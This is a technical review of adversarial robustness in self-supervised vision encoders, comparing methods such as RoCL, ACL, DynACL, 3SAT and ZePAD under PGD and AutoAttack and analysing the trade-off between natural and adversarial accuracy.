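DINOv2, the successor to DINO, was trained on more than 140 million images. It is more accurate than DINO but less robust to small perturbations. With a ViT-B, DINOv2 scores 84.4% on unperturbed ImageNet images and DINO scores 78.0%. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, DINOv2 drops to 52.3% and DINO to 58.4%. Under 40-step PGD, DINOv2 scores 48.6% and DINO 57.9%. Çağatan and colleagues warn against direct comparisons, because the training data differ and the smaller DINOv2 encoders learned by imitating the largest one.

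*Robustness Tokens*, a 2025 paper on defending transformers, also reports that DINOv2 is extremely vulnerable, in this case to PGD attacks on its features.

The attack in *Robustness Tokens* (2025) lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features without using a probe, so a badly trained probe can't explain the drop. The experiments concentrate on DINOv2, so they don't show that it is more fragile than other encoders.

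In *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Parmar compared three larger transformers, DINOv2-Large, DINOv2-Giant and MoCo v3-Large, using ImageNet probes. At a radius of 1/255, DINOv2-Giant kept 12.1% accuracy under PGD and MoCo v3-Large kept 6.0%. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, DINOv2-Giant kept 3.3% and MoCo v3-Large kept 3.9%. DINOv2-Giant's six-point lead under PGD had clearly disappeared, but the 0.6-point gap under AutoAttack is too small to rank the two models with confidence.

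Part of MoCo v3's weakness came from its probe, which included a batch-normalisation layer. When Parmar removed the layer, MoCo v3's accuracy rose from 6.0% to 11.3% under PGD and from 3.9% to 6.3% under AutoAttack, while its natural accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The same change made the DINOv2 encoders less robust, and DINOv2-Giant's accuracy fell to 3.1% under AutoAttack.

In evaluation mode, the layer only rescales and shifts each feature, so a probe without it could represent the same function. MoCo v3's accuracy under PGD nearly doubled because the probe's effective weights changed, while the encoder stayed the same.

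## Encoders pretrained against attacks

A linear probe can't add much robustness if the encoder's features are unstable, so researchers have also tried to make the features robust during pretraining. Supervised adversarial training, which needs a label for every image, perturbs each training image to raise the classification loss, then updates the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. Adversarial contrastive pretraining doesn't need labels because it trains the encoder to match two views of the same photograph. It perturbs one view until the encoder no longer matches it to the other, then updates the encoder to bring their features closer together.

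### RoCL and the label-free attack

RoCL, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from two augmented views of an image, v and v′. PGD then turns v into an attacked view v*:

v* ← Π( v* + α · sign(∇ L(v*; v′)) )

This is the usual PGD update with the contrastive loss L in place of cross-entropy. Raising L pushes v* away from v′ in feature space and toward the views of other images. The encoder then trains on all three views, with the loss

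L(v; v′, v*) + λ · L(v*; v′)

In the first term, v has two positives. The numerator of the SimCLR loss sums the exponentials of both similarities, so the term can be fairly low even if only one positive is close to v. The second term, weighted by λ, depends only on the attacked view, v*. Suppose v and v′ have a similarity of 0.9, v* has a similarity of 0.1 to both, ten negatives have a similarity of 0, and the temperature is 0.5. Raising the similarity of v* to 0.9 lowers the first term by 0.26 and the second by 1.24, before weighting.

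Kim and colleagues compared RoCL with SimCLR and two supervised methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 under PGD-20 attacks at 8/255. They trained standard probes on the SimCLR and RoCL encoders, while the supervised methods train the encoder and classifier together.

| Training method | Labels in training the encoder | Natural | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | no | 91.25% | 0.63% |
| RoCL | no | 83.71% | 40.27% |
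| Supervised adversarial training | yes | 81.63% | 44.50% |
| TRADES | yes | 77.03% | 48.01% |

RoCL's adversarial accuracy was almost 40 points higher than SimCLR's, but its natural accuracy was 7.5 points lower. Under PGD, RoCL was within 4.2 points of supervised adversarial training, though later tests with AutoAttack found a much larger gap.

Kim and colleagues also report that RoCL resists types of attack not used in its training. At an l2 radius of 0.25, its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 72.3% for a network trained with supervised adversarial training. At 0.5, RoCL's accuracy was 63.8% and the supervised network's was 59.3%. Doubling the radius lowered RoCL's accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 13 for the supervised network. Such a small drop may mean that the attack failed to find the worst perturbations, so RoCL's lead at 0.5 is weak evidence of greater robustness.

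### ACL and separate batch statistics

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL, at about the same time. Its best version has two streams, one for clean views and one for attacked views. Each training step works as follows:

1. Augment every image in the batch twice to get two clean views.
2. Run five PGD steps on copies of both views, choosing the two perturbations together to maximise the contrastive loss between them.
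3. Compute one contrastive loss for the clean pair and another for the attacked pair.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the network.

Unlike RoCL, ACL never compares a clean view with an attacked one. Its clean and attacked streams affect each other only through the weights they share. They share all weights except those in the batch-normalisation layers, where each stream has its own statistics and its own learned scale and shift.

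Jiang and colleagues keep separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images because the two can produce very different values inside the network. Suppose one internal value has a mean of 0.5 for clean images and 0.9 for attacked ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With separate statistics, both means become 0 after normalisation. If equal numbers of both are pooled, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the next layer receives clean values centred on about −0.7 and attacked values centred on about +0.7. In ACL, pooling the statistics lowered accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, from 52.8% to 40.1% under attack and from 82.2% to 73.2% on clean images.

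After pretraining, the user has to choose one set of statistics. With the same convolutional weights and a standard probe on CIFAR-10, the clean set gave 91.0% natural and 0.2% adversarial accuracy, and the attacked set gave 79.8% and 30.3%. An ACL encoder loaded with the clean set is therefore about as vulnerable to attack as SimCLR.

### AdvCL and the unaugmented image

During pretraining, RoCL and ACL attack augmented views, which may be small, recoloured crops, but at test time the attacker perturbs the full image. AdvCL, the method from *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), instead attacks the original image x and makes two other changes.

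AdvCL adds a view that contains only the image's fine detail. It uses a Fourier transform to split the image into patterns of different spatial frequency, then removes the low frequencies, which carry smooth shading and large shapes. The contrastive loss pulls together four views of each image: two ordinary augmented views, the attacked original and the high-frequency version.

AdvCL's other change is to add pseudo-labels, which are meant to make the features separate classes as well as individual images. A separate encoder, pretrained with SimCLR on ImageNet without labels, computes features for the CIFAR-10 images, and k-means uses these features to sort the images into groups. AdvCL treats the group numbers as class labels and adds an ordinary adversarial classification loss. It does this for 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups and averages the losses, because the true number of classes is treated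 as unknown during pretraining.

The paper tests different sets of views with a standard probe on CIFAR-10:

| Views in the contrastive loss | Natural | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two augmented views, one attacked | 77.1% | 42.1% |
| Two augmented views, both attacked | 73.1% | 42.5% |
| Clean and attacked copies of both augmented views | 74.2% | 43.5% |
| Two clean augmented views and the attacked original | 80.2% | 50.2% |
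| The same three views and the high-frequency view | 80.9% | 50.5% |

In AdvCL, attacking the original image raised adversarial accuracy by 6.7 points over the best version that attacked augmented views. The high-frequency view added only 0.3 points. Removing the pseudo-labels from the full method lowered adversarial accuracy by 1.6 points and natural accuracy by 3.1 points. Most of AdvCL's gain therefore seems to come from attacking the original image. These adversarial accuracies were measured under PGD, and AutoAttack lowers the full method's accuracy to 42.6%.

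### DeACL and distillation in two stages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, split the problem in two. DeACL first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder for 1,000 epochs with no attacks. It then freezes this encoder as a teacher and trains a second encoder g, the student, with the loss

d(g(x), z) + 2 · d(g(x*), g(x))

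Here z is the teacher's feature vector for the image, x* is the attacked image, and d is a distance that shrinks as cosine similarity rises. The first term gives the student useful features, even though the teacher is vulnerable to attacks, and the second keeps those features stable under attack. Five PGD steps create x* by moving the student's features as far as possible from z. The loss has the same structure as TRADES. Training the student to match z directly on attacked images worked less well.

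Splitting training into two stages saves computation. Suppose contrastive learning needs M times as many training steps as supervised learning, and attacking the images makes each step take N times as long. Doing both at once takes M × N times as much computation, while doing them one after the other takes about M + N times as much. With M = 10 and N = 6, these are 60 and 16 times. Each stage can also have its own settings, such as weight decay, while a combined method has to compromise on them. The second stage can also use an encoder that is already pretrained, and Kowalczuk and colleagues chose DeACL partly because this takes much less computation than adversarial training from scratch.

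With a standard probe on CIFAR-10, DeACL reached 80.2% natural accuracy, 54.0% under PGD-20 and 45.3% under AutoAttack. The 8.6-point gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack is even larger than AdvCL's. A student that started from random weights still reached 44.6% under AutoAttack, so the method doesn't depend on copying the teacher's weights.

### DynACL and an augmentation schedule

In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) kept ACL's two streams and changed the augmentation during training. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation to learn useful features, but they argue that such augmentation harms robustness in two ways.

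Contrastive augmentation makes the training images unlike the test images, so stability on the training images carries over less well to the test images. The distance between the two distributions, by a standard measure, was about six times as large with contrastive augmentation as with the mild cropping and flipping of supervised adversarial training.

Contrastive augmentation also removes the separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, bringing the smallest distance between images of different classes close to zero. For example, some photographs from different classes contain plain black or white areas, and small crops of those areas can be identical.

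An earlier result from Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. When they trained TRADES, which uses labels, with RoCL's stronger augmentation, its accuracy under PGD fell from 48.0% to 42.7%. AdvCL's gain from attacking the unaugmented image also fits.

DynACL starts with the full augmentation strength, s = 1, and lowers it by 0.05 every 50 epochs over 1,000 epochs. At the start, a crop may cover as little as 10% of the image, and the program changes the colours of 80% of views. At s = 0.5, the minimum is 55% and the colour changes are milder and affect 40% of views. The weights of the two losses change as well:

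(1 − w) · clean loss + (1 + w) · adversarial loss, with w = ⅔ (1 − s)

Both losses start with a weight of 1. By the halfway point, the clean loss has a weight of 0.67 and the adversarial loss 1.33. The encoder thus learns general features first, and later training focuses more on robustness to nearly natural images.

An extended version, DynACL++, adds a short stage that uses pseudo-labels instead of true labels. It groups the images by running k-means on their features from the clean stream, and these groups serve as the pseudo-labels. It then trains a linear classifier on them with the attacked stream frozen, and finally trains the whole network adversarially with the TRADES loss for about 25 epochs.

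### One AutoAttack test for all the contrastive methods but DeACL

Luo and colleagues compared the methods with standard probes and AutoAttack. Each cell gives adversarial accuracy, then natural accuracy. AdvCL appears twice because its usual pseudo-labels depend on ImageNet data. For a fairer comparison, they also trained a version with pseudo-labels from an encoder pretrained on the same dataset.

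| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.2% / 84.4% | 23.3% / 59.0% | 29.2% / 49.4% |
| RoCL | 26.1% / 77.9% | 8.7% / 42.9% | 26.5% / 78.2% |
| ACL | 37.6% / 79.3% | 15.7% / 45.3% | 33.2% / 71.2% |
| AdvCL, same dataset only | 37.5% / 73.2% | 15.5% / 37.6% | 45.3% / 72.1% |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 42.6% / 80.9% | 19.8% / 48.3% | not tested |
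| DynACL | 45.0% / 77.4% | 19.3% / 45.7% | 46.6% / 69.7% |
| DynACL++ | 46.5% / 79.8% | 20.1% / 52.3% | 47.2% / 70.9% |

On CIFAR-10, RoCL is 20 points behind supervised adversarial training and DynACL is about one point behind. DynACL++ is 0.2 points ahead, and Luo and colleagues describe it as the first self-supervised method to beat ordinary supervised adversarial training. The lead is too small to mean much, since a similar supervised network trained with PGD-10 in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) averaged 46.95% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three runs. DynACL++ also uses the TRADES loss in its final training stage, which may explain part of its result, because TRADES did better than ordinary adversarial training in Kim and colleagues' supervised tests.

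Supervised training still clearly leads in natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and in both measures on CIFAR-100. Label-free training leads on STL-10, probably because it can use the dataset's 100,000 unlabelled images, while only 5,000 training images are labelled.

It is unclear how much AdvCL depends on ImageNet. In the original experiments, pseudo-labels from a CIFAR-10 encoder with ten clusters gave 80.3% natural accuracy, only half a point below the full method, but Luo and colleagues got 73.2% from their version without ImageNet. Natural accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so the two training runs must have differed, and AdvCL's 37.5% in the table may be too low.

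Training on one RTX 3090 GPU took 32.7 hours for ACL, 105.0 for AdvCL and 29.4 for DynACL. DynACL kept improving up to 2,000 epochs, whereas supervised adversarial training began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12 points of test robustness.

### Other datasets and few labels

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* tested frozen encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 on a new dataset, STL-10, using standard probes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

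| Pretraining | From CIFAR-10 | From CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 22.3% | 19.5% |
| RoCL | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| ACL | 25.3% | 21.8% |
| AdvCL | 25.7% | 20.9% |

ACL is two to three points ahead of supervised adversarial training here, but behind it when the pretraining and test data match. AdvCL's results are less informative because both STL-10's images and AdvCL's pseudo-labels come from ImageNet. All the encoders lose a lot of robustness on the new dataset.

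Label-free pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues pretrained with ACL on all the CIFAR-10 images, then trained a classifier on the labelled 1% (500 images) and used it to label the rest. They then adversarially trained the whole network on all the images. The generated labels were 86.7% accurate, compared with 37.7% for an earlier semi-supervised method without this pretraining. In Luo and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, this approach reached 45.7% accuracy with ACL and 47.0% with DynACL++, about the same as supervised adversarial training with every label. The encoders changed after pretraining, so these figures are not linear-probe results.

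### 3SAT and the remaining gap

Fang, He and colleagues (2025), in *3SAT*, removed augmentation from the adversarial part of training altogether. Their method adds two losses:

BYOL loss on two augmented views + s(t) · distance between the features of x and x*

Here x is the unaugmented image and x* is its attacked copy. BYOL uses no negatives, so 3SAT is self-supervised but not contrastive in the sense used here.

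A small perturbation barely changes the image, so early in training the encoder can make the second loss very small without learning anything useful. Training collapsed when Fang and colleagues gave both losses a constant weight, so they raise the weight s(t) gradually from 0 to 1. The increase starts at once on CIFAR-10, but only after 200 epochs without attacks on CIFAR-100. This delay raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.0% to 28.0% and natural accuracy from 51.1% to 57.9%.

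3SAT attacks one image per training step, whereas ACL and DynACL attack two. With five PGD steps, it needs 14 forward or backward passes through the network instead of 24. Its pretraining took 14.3 hours, about half as long as DynACL's.

3SAT also uses a single set of batch-normalisation statistics. When Fang and colleagues gave it two sets, a standard probe using the set for attacked images scored 38.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.7% for the single set. Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite for ACL. The two methods differ in their losses and in the images they attack, so separate statistics may help only with some training methods.

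Fang and colleagues compare these CIFAR-10 results with a supervised ResNet-18 that scores 55.5% under AutoAttack and 84.6% on clean images. It is a stronger baseline than ordinary adversarial training, partly because its training data also included images from a generative model.

| 3SAT encoder | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, standard probe | 89.1% | 49.7% |
| Frozen, adversarial probe | 88.2% | 54.8% |
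| Adversarially fine-tuned with labels | 93.6% | 66.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with a standard probe, 3SAT is 5.8 points behind the stronger supervised network but 3.5 points ahead of the ordinary supervised adversarial training in Luo and colleagues' table. On CIFAR-100, it is 4.8 points ahead of the ordinary method. With an adversarial probe, it is less than a point behind the stronger network on CIFAR-10. The remaining gap for frozen encoders therefore depends on the supervised method used for comparison and on how the probe is trained.

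After full fine-tuning, 3SAT is 11.3 points ahead of the stronger network. This result is unusual because fine-tuning mostly closed the gaps between the earlier self-supervised methods in the same comparison. The five for which Fang and colleagues list a fine-tuned result ended between 45.0% and 50.6%, even though their frozen encoders differed by up to 19 points. 3SAT's lead instead grew to 16 points with fine-tuning. The paper's ablations test the warm-up period, the augmentation and the batch statistics, but they don't explain this increase. They also don't test 3SAT with SimCLR as its base, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from BYOL.

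*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) avoids adversarial pretraining by putting a linear classifier on features from a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, changing the feature settings raised natural accuracy from 64% to 82% but lowered accuracy under attack from 35% to 5%.

### A 2026 defence for public encoders

All these methods require control over pretraining, but many users download an encoder that someone else has trained. An attacker can download the same encoder and use it to make perturbations intended to mislead any classifier built on it, without knowing the classifier's task or data. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents ZePAD, a defence against this attack.

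ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own three-layer classifier. Two are public encoders pretrained with different methods, which the defender fine-tunes on labeled adversarial images. The fine-tuning loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty for changing the relative distances between images in feature space. The defender trains the third encoder from scratch on clean local data, using SimCLR in the experiments.

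The final prediction is a weighted average of the three classifiers' probabilities. If a classifier's highest class probability is m, its weight is proportional to

m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

If the three classifiers' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the first classifier gets about 75% of the total weight. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on ordinary images and the fine-tuned encoders on attacked ones.

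The main tests of ZePAD use AdvEncoder, an attack designed for public encoders, at a radius of 10/255. Across eleven ResNet-18 encoders pretrained and tested on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 22.4% to 78.3% and average natural accuracy from 93.3% to 93.6%. With SimCLR as the public encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 47.1% to 74.7%. The "zero sacrifice" in the title holds only on average, since natural accuracy fell by 1.2 points for MoCo v2+ and 3.8 points for SupCon. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 93.2%, probably because ZePAD adds an encoder trained on CIFAR-10.

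Much of the protection seems to come from using encoders that the attacker did not target. In one test with a DINO encoder and animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.5% without the defence, 59.4% with all three encoders but no adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% with the full method. More than half of the gain came without any training on attacked images. The confidence weighting mattered less. In a test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 77.7% with the weighting and 75.8% with a plain average of the three classifiers.

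These results are not comparable with the PGD and AutoAttack figures for RoCL or DynACL, because even in the tests that the paper calls white-box, the attacker knows the two public encoders but not the locally trained one. A white-box attacker in the usual sense would compute gradients through all three encoders, their classifiers and the weighting rule, and could look for one perturbation that misleads them all. Even under the weaker attack, average accuracy for five of the encoders fell sharply as the radius grew, from 79.5% at 10/255 to 57.8% at 16/255.

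## How natural and adversarial accuracy trade off in experiments

Most adversarially pretrained encoders classify clean images less accurately than ordinary contrastive ones. The methods differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of that accuracy was traded for robustness. Experiments that change one setting and measure both clean and adversarial accuracy are more informative.

### One set of weights, four results

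The trade-off is clearest in ACL, whose ResNet-18 encoder stores one set of batch-normalisation values for clean images and another for attacked ones. Jiang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to train a standard probe and an adversarial probe on the encoder with each set of values.

| Batch-normalisation set | Probe | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | standard | 91.02% | 0.20% |
| Clean | adversarial | 82.63% | 0.28% |
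| Attacked | standard | 79.76% | 30.31% |
| Attacked | adversarial | 74.22% | 44.22% |

The two versions of the encoder share about 11 million convolutional weights and differ only in about 19,000 normalisation values (the mean, variance, scale and shift of each channel). Yet with a standard probe, one version classifies 30% of attacked images correctly and the other almost none, so the convolutional weights alone don't make an encoder robust. The normalisation values matter because they affect how much a small disturbance grows through the network and which units it switches on.

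The adversarial probes show how much robustness a linear classifier can recover from each version. With the clean set, adversarial training of the probe reduced the number of correct answers on the 10,000 clean test images by 839 and raised the number on the attacked images by eight. With the attacked set, it lowered the clean count by 554 and raised the attacked count by 1,391. An adversarial probe can shift its weight toward stable features only if the encoder computes some.

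At this radius, a linear classifier can probably get almost no robustness from the clean version's features. A poor training run is an unlikely explanation for the 0.28%, because cross-entropy is convex in a linear probe's weights and stays convex when the loss is computed on the worst perturbation of each image. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, although PGD may not find the worst perturbations.

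The 14-point gain with the attacked set is less certain. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* also compares the two kinds of probe on ACL, and reports 42.9% adversarial accuracy with a standard probe and 45.4% with an adversarial one. That is a gain of only 2.5 points, with a 0.2-point drop in natural accuracy. The adversarial probes in the two papers have nearly the same adversarial accuracy, so most of the discrepancy comes from the standard probes. Jiang and colleagues' standard probe may have made poor use of features that were already fairly stable.

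The choice of normalisation set makes little difference when fine-tuning updates the whole network. Jiang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned both versions with labels. The clean set gave 82.5% natural and 52.4% adversarial accuracy, and the attacked set gave 82.2% and 52.8%.

### An adversarial probe on RoCL

Kim and colleagues tested standard and adversarial probes on RoCL against several kinds of attack. They trained the encoders and the adversarial probes only on l∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. By comparison, an l1 perturbation of size 7.84, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65/255.

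| Test | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, adversarial | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.71% | 80.43% | 85.99% | 80.79% |
| l∞, 8/255 | 40.27% | 47.69% | 43.56% | 45.33% |
| l∞, 16/255 | 9.55% | 15.53% | 11.38% | 16.85% |
| l2, 0.25 | 66.39% | 68.30% | 70.87% | 67.14% |
| l2, 0.5 | 63.82% | 66.19% | 67.59% | 64.61% |
| l1, 7.84 | 79.21% | 77.31% | 82.65% | 77.54% |
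| l1, 12 | 76.17% | 75.05% | 80.02% | 75.76% |

The adversarial probe raised accuracy under l2 attacks and lowered it under l1 attacks with the ResNet-18, but lowered accuracy under both with the ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues conclude that training the probe on one kind of attack weakens its robustness to others.

However, the adversarial probes get fewer images right under the l1 and l2 attacks only because they start from lower natural accuracy. On the ResNet-18, the l1 attack at a radius of 12 lowers the standard probe's accuracy by 7.5 points from its natural level and the adversarial probe's by 5.4. On the ResNet-50, the drops are 6.0 and 5.0 points. The l2 attacks also lower the adversarial probe's accuracy by less than the standard probe's on both networks.

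### Changing the attack used in pretraining

During pretraining, RoCL's attack raises the contrastive loss between two augmented views of an image. Kim and colleagues also tried using the original image as the target instead of the second view, and tried attacks that ignore the negatives and only increase the distance from the target. They used a ResNet-18 encoder and a standard probe.

| Attack loss | Target | Natural | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
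|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | second view | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Contrastive | original image | 87.96% | 36.60% | 11.78% |
| Mean squared error | second view | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
| Manhattan distance | second view | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
| Cosine similarity | second view | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

Using the original image as the target raised natural accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered adversarial accuracy at 8/255 by 3.7 points. Mean squared error raised natural accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by only 0.15 points at 8/255, though by 1.7 points at 16/255. Kim and colleagues call the contrastive loss the most effective of the four. That is true of adversarial accuracy, but most users would probably prefer the encoder trained with mean squared error.

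The poor result for cosine similarity is puzzling because, for vectors of length one, cosine similarity determines squared distance, so PGD would take the same steps with either loss. The 31-point gap must therefore come from differences in vector length or from some other detail of the implementation.

RoCL's loss has a second term, weighted by λ, that pulls the attacked view toward the clean second view. In shorter training runs of 500 epochs, a larger λ did not trade natural accuracy for robustness. Raising λ from 1/256 to 1/16 lowered adversarial accuracy from 38.1% to 35.1% and left natural accuracy at about 82.1%. Natural accuracy varied by less than a percentage point across all six weights Kim and colleagues tried.

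Natural and adversarial accuracy both rose when this term compared the attacked view with the second augmented view instead of its own clean version. Natural accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.8%, and adversarial accuracy from 30.0% to 36.7%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.8 and 3.4 points.

The training radius should control the trade-off more directly, because a radius of zero is ordinary contrastive training. Kim and colleagues trained all their robust encoders at 8/255, so their results don't show how much natural accuracy a smaller radius would save.

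### Augmentation strength and loss weights

Luo and colleagues varied ACL's augmentation strength, s, from 0 (only horizontal flips) to 1 (the full contrastive augmentation). Weaker augmentation raised adversarial accuracy but lowered natural accuracy. They considered s = 0.5 a reasonable compromise. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.8%, compared with 37.6% at full strength and 46.2% for supervised adversarial training.

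DynACL instead weakens the augmentation during training and gradually shifts weight from the clean loss to the adversarial one. Adding its parts to ACL one at a time shows the effect of each. The slowly changing copy in the table is a second encoder whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights.

| Method | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.3% | 37.6% |
| ACL with a final pseudo-label stage | 77.4% | 43.2% |
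| ACL with changing augmentation and loss weights | 75.8% | 44.9% |
| The same, with a slowly changing copy (DynACL) | 77.4% | 45.0% |
| DynACL with a final pseudo-label stage (DynACL++) | 79.8% | 46.5% |

The schedule on its own lowers natural accuracy by 3.6 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.3 points. The slowly changing copy then recovers some natural accuracy without reducing robustness. The pseudo-label stage trades one accuracy for the other when added to ACL but improves both when added to DynACL. As a result, DynACL++ beats ACL on both measures, although neither the schedule nor the pseudo-label stage does so alone.

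Luo and colleagues also varied how much the loss weights change during training. The rate in the table is the largest fraction by which the weight on the clean loss could fall and the weight on the adversarial loss could rise. All results are for DynACL++.

| Rate | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 44.8% |
| 1/3 | 79.6% | 45.6% |
| 1/2 | 79.9% | 46.2% |
| 2/3 | 79.8% | 46.5% |
| 1 | 80.5% | 46.0% |

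Natural and adversarial accuracy both improve as the rate increases to 1/2, so they don't trade off over that range. A rate of 1 gives the highest natural accuracy even though it almost removes the clean loss by the end of training, so the weight on the clean loss is a poor predictor of the final encoder's natural accuracy. Stopping the augmentation schedule at s = 0.3 instead of taking it toward zero had a similarly small effect, raising natural accuracy by 0.3 points and lowering accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points.

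### When a trade pays

Whether to accept lower natural accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

natural accuracy − q × (natural accuracy − adversarial accuracy)

In Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests, SimCLR has 91.25% natural and 0.63% adversarial accuracy, so if attackers alter a fraction q of inputs, its expected accuracy in percent is 91.25 − 90.62q. The expected accuracy of RoCL is 83.71 − 43.44q with a standard probe and 80.43 − 32.74q with an adversarial probe. SimCLR therefore has the highest expected accuracy of the three if attackers alter fewer than 16% of inputs, RoCL with a standard probe between 16% and 31%, and RoCL with an adversarial probe above 31%.

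In general, if a change costs L points of natural accuracy and gains G points of adversarial accuracy, it pays when q exceeds

L / (L + G)

With RoCL's ResNet-50, an adversarially trained linear probe has higher overall accuracy than a standard one only if attackers alter at least 75% of inputs. At a perturbation size of 8/255, generating RoCL's training attacks with a contrastive loss instead of mean squared error raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than 97% of inputs.

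For ACL, the clean set with a standard probe is best up to q = 27%, the attacked set with a standard probe is best between 27% and 28%, and the attacked set with an adversarial probe is best above 28%. The clean set with an adversarial probe is never best.

A stronger attack changes the calculation by lowering G. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* retested RoCL and reported 79.9% natural accuracy and 28.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. If SimCLR keeps its 91.25% natural accuracy and scores zero under AutoAttack, RoCL overtakes it when 29% of inputs are attacked, instead of 16%. Part of this increase comes from RoCL's lower natural accuracy in the retest.

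Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on several encoders with AutoAttack, which allows a fairer comparison. Each cell in the two middle columns gives natural accuracy, then adversarial accuracy. The last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Encoder | Standard probe | Adversarial probe | Adversarial probe pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.4% / 46.2% | 83.2% / 47.0% | 59% |
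| RoCL | 77.9% / 26.1% | 75.6% / 29.7% | 39% |
| ACL | 79.3% / 37.6% | 76.6% / 40.9% | 46% |
| AdvCL, same dataset only | 73.2% / 37.5% | 73.2% / 37.3% | never |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 80.9% / 42.6% | 79.4% / 42.5% | never |
| DynACL | 77.4% / 45.0% | 72.9% / 45.7% | 87% |
| DynACL++ | 79.8% / 46.5% | 78.8% / 48.0% | 39% |

Some of these differences are under a point, so the thresholds are rough. Still, an adversarial probe is a poor choice for most of these encoders unless attacks are very common. For AdvCL with ImageNet, the probe appeared to add 1.6 points of robustness under PGD, but it added none under AutoAttack.

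The calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an attacked image is c times as harmful as one on a clean image, the threshold becomes L / (L + cG). With c = 10, RoCL overtakes SimCLR when attackers alter 1.9% of inputs. The calculation also uses the same q for every encoder, but attackers may well try more often against a classifier that is easy to fool.

### Trading accuracy and improving both measures

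A new encoder with lower natural accuracy and higher adversarial accuracy than an old one may not be a real advance. One test is to compare it with a system that picks at random between two existing classifiers for each image. The system's natural accuracy is the weighted average of theirs, and its adversarial accuracy is at least the weighted average of theirs, even if the attacker knows which classifier it will pick. A third classifier is useful only if it does better than such a mixture.

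ACL's attacked set with a standard probe barely passes this test, with 79.8% natural and 30.3% adversarial accuracy. A system that uses the attacked set with an adversarial probe for 67% of images and the clean set with a standard probe for the rest has the same natural accuracy and at least 29.7% adversarial accuracy. RoCL with a standard probe passes by a much wider margin. It reaches 40.3% under PGD, while a mixture of SimCLR and RoCL's adversarial probe with the same natural accuracy is guaranteed only 33.4%.

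Raising both natural and adversarial accuracy is clearer evidence of progress than raising one at the expense of the other. Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of pretraining a network before adversarial fine-tuning. Without pretraining, the network reached 79.9% natural and 49.4% adversarial accuracy. Contrastive pretraining on attacked pairs alone lowered natural accuracy to 78.7% and raised adversarial accuracy to 50.1%. ACL, which combines clean and attacked pairs, raised both, to 82.2% and 52.8%. These improvements show that the weaker methods had not reached an unavoidable limit, such as the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for some kinds of data.

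### Claims to have removed the trade-off

A claim that robustness can be gained without losing natural accuracy depends on the attack and the baseline. Kim and colleagues report two results that appear to show no such loss.

Adversarially fine-tuning RoCL with both labels and a self-supervised loss gave a ResNet-18 91.3% natural accuracy, the same as SimCLR, and 49.7% accuracy under PGD. With the larger ResNet-50, the same method reached only 84.7% natural accuracy, although every other method tested on both networks was more accurate on the larger one. The ResNet-18 result is therefore hard to rely on without a repeat and an AutoAttack test.

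Kim and colleagues also tried averaging RoCL's features over 30 randomly altered copies of each test image. This raised natural accuracy by 0.4 points and accuracy on adversarial images from another network by 0.1 points. Under an attack designed for random defences, which averages the gradient over many random alterations, accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary RoCL under PGD. The attacks differ, but the result gives no reason to think that averaging adds robustness.

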